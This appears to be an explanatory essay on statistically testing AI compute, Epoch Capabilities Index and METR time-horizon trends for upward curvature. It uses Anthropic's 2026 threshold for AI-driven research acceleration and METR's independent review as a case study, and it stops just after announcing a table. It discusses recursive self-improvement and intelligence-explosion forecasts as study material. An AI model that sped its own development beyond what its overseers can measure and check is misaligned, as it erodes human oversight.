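# Testing log-scale trends in AI training compute and benchmark scores for upward curvature, and reading a null result

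## What a bend in a log-scale trend means, and why forecasters look for one

People who measure progress in artificial intelligence usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. They plot both the amount of computation developers use to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers to fit large amounts of data, and some measure of what the finished model can do. Both trends have been roughly straight for years, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth, the same multiplication every year. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development expect faster than exponential growth, which would bend the line upward at some point. Whether the line has bent is an ordinary statistical question, but a negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one.

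### Straight, bent up, bent down

The table shows four years of growth under three different rules for a quantity that starts at 1 and grows 4.5-fold in the first year. In steady exponential growth, the quantity grows 4.5-fold every year. In faster-than-exponential growth, the yearly multiple rises from 4.5 to 6, then 8, then 10. In the S-curve, the quantity grows quickly at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling of 30. The table also gives the base-ten logarithm of each value, which counts the tenfold steps (orders of magnitude) above the starting point.

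| Year | Steady exponential | log | Faster than exponential | log | S-curve | log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.65 | 4.5 | 0.65 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 20.3 | 1.31 | 27 | 1.43 | 14.2 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 91.1 | 1.96 | 216 | 2.33 | 24.7 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 410 | 2.61 | 2,160 | 3.33 | 28.8 | 1.46 |

On ordinary graph paper, the steady and the faster series both start low and then shoot up, and few people could tell which was which. The difference shows on a log scale. The logarithm of the steady series rises by about 0.65 every year, which makes a straight line. The logarithm of the faster series rises by 0.65, 0.78, 0.90 and 1.00 in successive years, so its slope increases, and that increase is the bend. The logarithm of the S-curve rises by ever smaller steps, so it bends down. All three series are identical for the first year, and after two years the faster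 series is only a third above the steady one.

The word "acceleration" can mislead here. In the everyday sense, the steady series accelerates, since it gains 3.5 units in its first year and about 319 in its fourth. On a logarithmic scale, it rises in a straight line and doesn't accelerate. A finding of "no bend" is therefore compatible with enormous change. Steady growth of 4.5 times a year multiplies a quantity by about 8,300 in six years.

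### Training compute

The argument relies mostly on three data series. The simplest to define is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, counts it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or one doubling every 5.2 months. Along the trend for the five largest models, the total increase is roughly 10,000-fold.

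Many of the individual figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that papers often omit training compute, so Epoch's staff work it out from a model's size and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch AI's *Large Scale AI Models* labels these estimates "confident" if they are good to within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. A factor of 3 is 0.48 on the logarithmic axis, which is more than the gap between the steady and the accelerating series in the table after three years. Errors in single records partly cancel over many models, provided they are not all in the same direction.

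### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Compute is an input, and researchers measure the resulting ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100%. Any one benchmark separates models only within a narrow band of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. The later models o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading. Scores on a single benchmark therefore tend to trace an S-curve over time even when the underlying progress is steady, so the bends in that curve are of little use to a forecaster.

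Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, got round this by placing all the models and all the benchmarks on one scale. Their method resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It rests on one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model's score depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how sharply the score changes with that gap. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

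Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on Epoch's scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

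Rearranging the formula shows that the odds of success, score/(1 − score), equal e^(α(C − D)). Each additional point of capability, C, therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, about 1.23 on ARC-AGI. C already behaves like a logarithm, so researchers plot it on a linear axis.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so if capability rises in a straight line over time, that trend is not an artifact of the method.

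Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its scale is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty, or stretching the whole scale while shrinking the benchmarks' slopes to match, would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the developer Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A trend's slope in points per year therefore means nothing by itself, as Epoch AI points out, but a change in the slope does indicate faster or slower progress, which is enough for a test of curvature.

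The weak point is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues concede that this isn't strictly true. Some of Anthropic's Claude models score higher than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images. The authors keep the single number because it is simple and still predicts most scores reasonably well.

### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its metric, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

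METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI system's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI system on each task, typically six times, and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

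The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long a model can work unattended. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Horizons measured on METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks also don't carry over to office work in general. The measure is attractive because it covers a wide range. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites METR's estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a factor of 180, or seven and a half doublings, and only a logarithmic axis can show both ends legibly.

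Equal multiplications of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the relation from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it was a straight line. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of that time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. If a developer's models improved steadily, their plotted horizon would rise faster between 2 and 30 minutes and then slow down, so the trend would bend up and then down without any change in the rate of progress.

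In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite held too few tasks of that length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present METR's November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added tasks that take people far longer, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

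The two capability measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). When Epoch launched the ECI, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. As long as that relationship holds, linear growth in the ECI is equivalent to exponential growth in the horizon.

### Why AI research might bend the line

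The argument for expecting a bend goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine with superhuman intelligence could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote the passage and dispute that the explosion is certain, but they take seriously the feedback loop of machines designing better machines.

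*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in two steps. First, AI systems that can do research add to the effective research workforce. Second, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The first step is under way to some degree. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025.

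Improvements that make researchers more productive can raise the growth rate itself. If a research team of fixed size makes training 10% more efficient every month, efficiency grows exponentially, which appears as a straight line on a log scale. If each improvement also makes the team more productive, the gain might be 11% the next month and 12% the month after. The monthly multiple then rises, as in the accelerating column of the table. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse, with today's researchers ten times fewer or ten times slower. Progress would probably slow dramatically, so a tenfold increase in effective researchers should matter too.

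They also describe four frictions that could slow this feedback loop. Discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some research tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. Some processes also take time, and the largest training runs last three months or more. Feedback alone does not bend the line, since better chips have long helped engineers design better chips. The loop must be strong enough to outweigh the frictions, a condition that economists can state exactly.

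The argument does not apply equally to all three series. A developer can use a better model for research almost immediately, so feedback through software should appear first in measures of capability. Training compute depends on chips and buildings, and according to Epoch's figures, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A forecaster who expects software-driven acceleration therefore has no strong reason to expect training compute to bend at the same time.

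An upward bend would not prove that the feedback loop had taken hold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which a rise in ordinary research productivity speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying. A forecaster who finds a bend has reason to look for feedback, but still has to work out the cause.

### Null hypotheses and confidence intervals

Real series scatter around their trends, so nobody can tell by eye whether a trend has bent. A statistical test starts with a null hypothesis, a claim that the analyst keeps unless the data count heavily enough against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the slope has not changed and the wobbles are noise. The analyst then calculates how often noise of that size around a straight line would produce at least as much apparent curvature as the data show. If this would happen less than one time in twenty, the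 conventional threshold, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis in favour of a bend.

A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range. An analyst who repeated the whole exercise many times on fresh data, computing a 95% interval each time, would capture the true value in about 95% of cases. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It obtained the interval by bootstrapping, that is, by recomputing the horizon on many random resamples of the data. The top of the range is eleven times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. One of the main authors of the time-horizon paper, writing for METR, says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He has more faith in the slope of the long-run trend, since an error of this size matters less in a series that spans several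 orders of magnitude. (For the ECI, Epoch reports 90% credible intervals, a Bayesian relative of the confidence interval: given the model and its starting assumptions, the true value lies inside with 90% probability.)

A null result means that a bent curve does not fit the data significantly better than a straight line. This can happen because the series is straight, or because the data are too few or too noisy to reveal a bend. Suppose two analysts each divide the slope after some date by the slope before it, so that 1 means no change. One gets an interval from 0.9 to 1.1, the other from 0.6 to 2.4. Both report a null result, but only the first has ruled out a doubling of the growth rate. The second could have foreseen this limitation by calculating the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a bend of a given size.

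## State the expected regime before looking at the data

An analyst can calculate a test's power only against a bend of a stated size, so a forecast has to include one. No result could contradict the forecast "AI progress will accelerate", because it leaves out the size, series, date and cause of the bend. The series matters because training compute, the ECI and the time horizon may well bend at different times. Without a date, a forecaster whose line stays straight can always wait another year, and any bend counts as a success if the forecast doesn't include a cause.

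Vagueness also leads to false positives. Someone with three series, several possible starting years and a free choice of break date can run dozens of tests, and noise alone will push a few of them past the 5% significance threshold. In twenty independent tests on series with straight underlying trends, the chance of finding at least one false bend is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Tests that share data are not independent, which lowers the figure, but it stays well above 5%.

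The remedy is to write down the expected regime before looking at the data. A regime is a period in which a series follows one rule of growth. The written description states the rule, the condition that starts the period, and the reason to expect the series to follow the rule.

### The parts of a testable statement

Suppose a forecaster believes that automated research will double the pace of AI progress. The table turns this belief into a testable statement. The start condition and the dates are only illustrations.

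| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Series and scale | The highest ECI score of any model released so far, in points on a linear axis, from a set of benchmarks frozen beforehand |
| Start condition | An outside evaluator reports that an AI system completes half of a fixed set of month-long AI research tasks without human help |
| Slope afterwards | At least 30 points a year, twice the recent 15 |
| Minimum duration | 12 months from the start condition |
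| Cause | AI systems do research that people did before |
| Deadline | The start condition occurs by the end of 2028 |
| Result against it | The 95% interval for the 12-month slope lies wholly below 30 |

The forecast is a strong claim. At roughly 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, a rise of 15 points a year multiplies the horizon by 8, and a rise of 30 points multiplies it by 64. A rise of 20 points a year would be a real acceleration but would still fall short of the forecast.

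The start condition must be observable without looking at the series. If the forecaster says the regime begins "when the feedback loop takes hold" and then identifies the loop by the bend in the series, the statement is circular.

The minimum duration matters because steady and doubled progress take time to diverge. If the frontier is at 170 when the condition occurs, a year of steady progress takes it to 185 and a year of doubled progress takes it to 200, but after three months the gap is less than 4 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a score on the company's own version of the index with a 95% interval more than 9 points wide, so a verdict after three months would depend largely on luck.

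Freezing the benchmarks stops the analyst from choosing new ones after seeing which models do well on them, but a frozen set can be too easy. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.08, roughly the values for WeirdML, the ECI formula predicts a score of 96% for a model at 185 and 99% for a model at 200. A few faulty questions could hide that difference. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 190, the predicted scores are 40% and 69%. The analyst therefore has to include benchmarks that current models mostly fail in the frozen set.

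A forecast that names a cause should also predict what else would be observed if that cause were at work. If AI labour drives the rise, the growth rate of training compute should not have doubled over the same months, and developers who use AI heavily in research should pull ahead of those who don't. If compute growth did double, the slope could match the forecast without supporting the claim that AI labour was the cause.

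The deadline separates errors about timing from errors about mechanism. If no AI system meets the start condition by the end of 2028, the forecaster was wrong about the timing, and the claim about what follows remains untested. If a system meets the condition and the index still rises 15 points a year, the forecaster was wrong about the mechanism. The last row also allows for an inconclusive result, such as an interval from 22 to 38. An interval from 18 to 26 would show that progress had sped up but would still refute the forecast.

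### Gradual curvature, a break and a one-time jump

Forecasters use "acceleration" for three shapes. In gradual curvature, the slope rises continuously. In a break, the slope changes at one point and keeps its new value. In a one-time jump, the series steps up and then resumes its old slope from a higher level. The table shows how many points a capability index gains in each half-year if the old slope is 15 points a year. The break and the jump come after the first year.

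| Half-year | Straight | Gradual | Break | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 12.2 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 14.1 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Total after two years | 30 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 15.9 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 17.8 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Total after three years | 45 | 78.8 | 75 | 60 |

After two years the three accelerating series are level, 15 points above the straight one. An analyst who compares only the start and the end can't tell them apart, though they imply very different futures. The jump is the first to become distinguishable, because its gains fall back to 7.5 points in the fourth half-year. Gradual curvature and a break are still within 4 points of each other after three years.

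The jump is the most likely of the three to mislead a hasty analyst. Fitting two straight segments after eighteen months gives a late slope of 45 points a year for the jump and 30 for the break, so the jump looks like the stronger acceleration even though it is temporary. The long straight trend is itself made up of small jumps from new model releases, so a single high point is weak evidence of a new slope.

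Each shape also fits a different kind of cause. A new and larger class of model or a single good training idea would produce a jump. Tools that make researchers slightly more productive with every release would produce gradual curvature. Removing a bottleneck would produce a break, for example when AI systems learn to do the last part of the research process that still needed people.

### How strong the feedback must be

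Cunningham and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper, ask how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be for progress to speed up of its own accord. A standard growth model shows the form of the answer. Let A be the level of AI software and R the amount of research effort. The growth rate of A is

g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is normally below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for experiments. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

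With a fixed human workforce, R stays constant and growth slows as A rises. If AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do rises in proportion to A, then A replaces R and the equation becomes g = c · A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ exceeds β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if β is larger.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the growth rate doubles only after five doublings of A. Self-sustaining feedback of this strength would first appear as gentle curvature, so a forecaster who expects it should not predict a doubled slope in the first year.

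Partial automation raises the threshold for acceleration. If people still do part of the work, research effort rises only with A^s, where s is below 1, and growth speeds up when s · λ exceeds β. With the same numbers, s must exceed two-thirds. Automation could advance smoothly for years with s below that level, and the line would show no self-sustaining acceleration. This gives the forecaster a reason to name a start condition and suggests what it should measure.

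The economist William Nordhaus applied the same approach to whole economies in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He built a growth model in which information technology can replace other inputs, worked out which patterns should appear in economic statistics if explosive growth were near, and then checked for them. For instance, productivity growth should accelerate, and owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. He concluded that a singularity was not near. He required several signs together, so that a temporary rise in one wouldn't be mistaken for explosive growth. But national statistics would respond late to a loop that began inside a few laboratories, so his negative result provides little evidence about a series like the ECI.

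### Predictions of faster-than-exponential time horizons

Soon after METR's first time-horizon paper came out in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who led the *AI 2027* scenario, responded that he expected the trend to be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking perhaps 10% less calendar time than the one before. This is far better than "progress will accelerate" because it specifies a series and a formula for the curve.

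Under this formula, if the first doubling takes T months, the later ones take 0.9T, 0.81T and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into T/(1 − 0.9), or 10T. With a first doubling of 7 months, the horizon becomes infinite in under six years. Yet the curve looks almost straight at first. By the time it has completed four doublings, a steady trend with the same start has completed about 3.4, and the two horizons differ by a factor of 1.5. That is within the error bars on a single model, which according to METR have historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction. After ten doublings the gap is a factor of 11, well outside those error bars.

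Kokotajlo gave two reasons. First, almost by definition, an AI system that can do any task a professional can do, however long, has an infinite horizon, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity. Second, a system that manages one-hour tasks but fails at ten-hour tasks must lack some skill that only the longer tasks need. He guessed that fewer skills separate ten-day tasks from one-day tasks than separate one-hour tasks from six-minute tasks. If AI systems acquire skills at a constant rate, the later doublings should come faster.

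The argument from definition includes no date, so no finite run of data could refute it. It also needn't shorten anyone's forecast. Someone who thought a ten-year horizon was enough for general intelligence, and now learns that the horizon must become infinite, has only added a later milestone to their forecast.

AI systems may fail at long tasks because they make fatal mistakes at some small constant rate, h per hour, which leads to a different prediction from the argument from skills. A system's chance of finishing a task of t hours is then e^(−ht), and its 50% horizon is 0.69/h. Each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon, so halving it at regular intervals gives a straight line on a log scale, and the horizon stays finite as long as any errors remain. Because the two explanations differ on why AI systems fail, transcripts of failed runs could help to decide between them before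 the trend data can.

Neither of Kokotajlo's reasons involves AI speeding up AI research. He listed that separately as another source of acceleration, along with the rising cost of compute and data, which would slow the trend. An upward bend in the time horizon would therefore fit at least two of his causes, and a straight line could result from accelerating and slowing effects that offset each other. His prediction also had no start condition or minimum duration. He did set a loose deadline by writing that an acceleration already under way would be clear by the summer of 2025 and would shorten his timelines. He didn't say how straight the line would have to be to count against his prediction.

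Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, later built the idea into a public forecasting model. One of its parameters, d, sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. The trend is exponential if d is 1, faster than exponential if d is below 1, and slower if d is above 1. The forecast depends heavily on d. METR reports that plausible values put the first "Automated Coder", the model's term for an AI that can take over coding, anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on which value is right. In one version of the model, raising d from 0.92 to 1 with the other settings at their defaults delays superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With settings chosen to match the *AI 2027* scenario, raising d from 0.85 to 1 delays it from December 2027 to November 2034.

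An analyst can still turn d into a prediction. If research inputs keep growing at their present pace and the current doubling time is four months, a d of 0.85 means the doubling time should halve to two months in a little over a year. With a d of 0.92, halving should take about two years. Twelve to fifteen months of data could therefore count against a d of 0.85, provided there are enough long tasks to measure the change. With a d of 0.98, halving takes more than eight years, and no test in the near future could distinguish the trend from a straight line, although the model's output would still differ.

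### Anthropic's test of its own progress

The AI developer Anthropic has made the most complete attempt to tie a measured bend to a stated regime. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, explains the version then in force. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic summarises the second condition as two years of progress in one.

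Anthropic wanted a threshold that isolates the feedback loop in its early stages, so it counts only acceleration that comes from AI, not from hiring more people or buying more chips. It still starts by measuring overall progress. Anthropic argues that if capabilities show no acceleration, it can be reasonably sure there is no AI-driven acceleration, and if they do accelerate, it has to investigate the cause.

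The first half of this argument holds only if the test is powerful enough to find a bend that matters and nothing else is slowing down at the same time. If growth in compute fell while AI made researchers faster, the overall trend could stay straight and the feedback would go unnoticed. On the test's power, Anthropic judges, without a calculation, that the past trend has been steady enough that a meaningful departure should show.

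Anthropic measures capability with a private version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic takes the highest-scoring configuration of each Claude model and drops any model that doesn't advance the company's own frontier. It then picks a break, fits one straight segment before it and another after, and divides the late slope by the early one to get a slope ratio. Anthropic repeated the calculation with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

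The ratio of the late slope to the early slope ranges from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the break is placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the late segment is then only the single step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

A one-time jump would produce this sensitivity. Anthropic later placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line it had fitted to eight models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. If the extra 5.8 points are spread over two months, the slope ratio is about 3.6. It is 2.1 over four and a half months, roughly the time since Opus 4.5, and 1.4 over a year. The ratio keeps falling as the late segment lengthens, whereas after a lasting change of slope it would level off.

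Anthropic checked its method by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model would have looked like a break at the time. An upward bend remained, but its size varied a lot. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because few are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. It also says it doesn't know whether the new slope will last.

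### Why Anthropic did not count the bend

Anthropic accepted that its trajectory had bent upward but denied that AI had doubled the pace. It gave four reasons, some much stronger than others.

The most direct reason is that people made the advances behind the jump. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved, who confirmed that the earlier, weaker models available at the time had not helped significantly. If true, this settles the matter. But Anthropic concedes that this is the reason it can least substantiate in public, because the details are commercially sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

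A second reason is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects what earlier models contributed, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors. This is a fair defence of one model, but it has no bearing on whether a regime of AI-driven acceleration has begun, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

The third reason rests on a calculation from a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff put their productivity with Mythos Preview at about four times what it would be without AI, on a geometric average. Anthropic estimates that this less than doubles the overall rate of progress, because testing ideas also takes computing power, and that a doubling would require roughly ten times as much uplift. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.19 and a present speed-up of about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI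 safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75. This implies an exponent of 0.40, so a productivity gain of less than sixfold would double progress. The two estimates start from the same survey but disagree about how near the doubling threshold is, so a test stated in advance needs to specify the exponent as well as the slope.

Lastly, Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that this check has a selection bias, because examining only the impressive claims tends to shrink them and can't reveal contributions that nobody noticed.

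The overall verdict rested mainly on the other route to the threshold. Staff used the model daily, and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### What later models showed

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored about one point above the old trend, well within the error bars. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi took this as a sign that Mythos Preview had scored above the trend because of its extra size, which would make its gain a one-time jump. The evidence is consistent with that reading but doesn't prove it. Opus 4.7 is in a smaller model class, and Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally only since late February, so any help it gave in developing Opus 4.7 would barely have had time to show.

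In July Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 had also been on trend but that Opus 5, with an AECI of 162.1, was the first Opus model above the trend. It did not interpret this as a further change of slope, and called the picture inconclusive. Opus 5 nominally had the highest score, but its lead over Mythos 5, at 161.3, was far smaller than the margin of error, so Anthropic treated it as a non-frontier model and left it out of the slope ratio. A rule that counted every nominal record would have added a later model with almost no gain and lowered the late slope. Either rule is defensible, which is a good reason to choose one before looking at the data.

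In the same system card, Anthropic said that it did not observe a "sustained" AI-attributable doubling of its pace, but did not say how many months a doubling must last to count as sustained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, described the model's effect on internal research as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again found no sustained AI-attributable doubling. Both cards cite outside testing consistent with this conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had meanwhile updated the threshold.

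In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported a different result, drawing on internal data and interviews. According to figures quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the AECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

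The new result depended partly on which models the series included. METR could see three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained between July and October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the released models alone are compatible with a single step at Mythos Preview followed by the old rate of progress, but the unreleased ones rule that out. Including them also raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A steeper slope visible to Anthropic's staff could therefore look like a jump to the public. A forecast about "the frontier" has to specify whether it means released or trained models, and only insiders can check a forecast about trained models.

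METR's figures also show that the wording of the threshold matters. At a ratio of 1.9, the extra pace is 0.9 times the baseline. If AI caused just over half of that extra, it raised the pace by a factor of about 1.5, and if it caused all of it, by 1.9. Neither would be enough under a strict reading of "an AI-attributable doubling". Yet thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold.

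Anthropic soon agreed, on different grounds. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company told investors in a 10 November filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold, but that the assessment was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of research. It can be sensible for a safety rule to take effect before the evidence is complete, because waiting could do harm. But expected progress is a forecast, and the filing is no substitute for the measurement that would confirm it.

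### When the developer judges the cause

The case depends on attribution, and one objection is that Anthropic judged this itself. It picked the internal benchmarks, interviewed its own employees and withheld the details of the advance it credited to people. It also had an interest in the answer, because the threshold is part of its own safety rules. An outsider who accepted the slope ratio in April still had to trust Anthropic's explanation.

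METR's review answers part of this. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers and had complete independence in its conclusions, many of which match his own. METR, an outside body, reported that the pace had roughly doubled and that AI was the main reason, so it was plainly not repeating what Anthropic had said earlier.

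Readers still can't check the reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and increase the risk that worries METR. His argument has some force, but it would apply to any important finding about the cause of the speed-up, so the public would never see the decisive evidence.

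A forecaster can reduce this dependence by naming the rival causes beforehand and saying what evidence would reveal each one. METR's check on training compute is an example, because compute growth is recorded separately. A new class of larger model would show up as a jump that smaller models don't share. Human ingenuity is the hardest rival cause to rule out. People interviewed afterward may tidy up the story, so a dated log of who or what proposed each important idea would be more reliable, if it were kept before anyone knew the benchmark scores and were open to an outside evaluator.

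## Choose the scale, the models and the period

A forecaster who has written down a series, a slope and a deadline still has to choose the vertical scale, which models to include and the period to cover before fitting any curve. Each choice can create or remove a bend in the trend.

### How the scale makes the shape

Ho and colleagues published a formula that converts their capability score C into a time horizon in minutes:

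time horizon = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

On their original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. In the table, C starts at GPT-4's score and rises by 0.55 a year, their estimate for frontier models. The table also includes an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.4 and a slope of 4. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

| Year | C | Time horizon | Log (base ten) of minutes | Benchmark score | Logit of score |
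|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 0.58 | 4% | −3.2 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 1.46 | 27% | −1.0 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 2.34 | 77% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 27.6 hours | 3.22 | 97% | 3.4 |

All five columns show the same progress. The capability score, the log of the horizon and the logit rise in straight lines. The horizon grows exponentially, and the benchmark score follows an S-curve.

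If h is the function that turns C into the plotted quantity, the curvature of the plot over time is

h″(C) · (C′)² + h′(C) · C″

When C rises at a constant rate, C″ is zero and only the first term remains, so any bend comes from the scale. A change of scale can also straighten any series that keeps rising. Relabeling each value with the date on which the trend reached it turns the axis into a measure of time, so the plot becomes a straight line.

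It is harder to create a sharp break than gradual curvature by changing the scale. A smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A change of scale can create or remove a sharp break only if it has a kink at the same level. The estimated ratio can still depend on the scale, because analysts estimate slopes over many months on each side and the factor changes over that time.

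### Four models on five scales

Real data show the same dependence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists ECI scores and, for many of the same models, average scores and time horizons on METR's original tasks. The table gives the yearly rates of change calculated from those figures.

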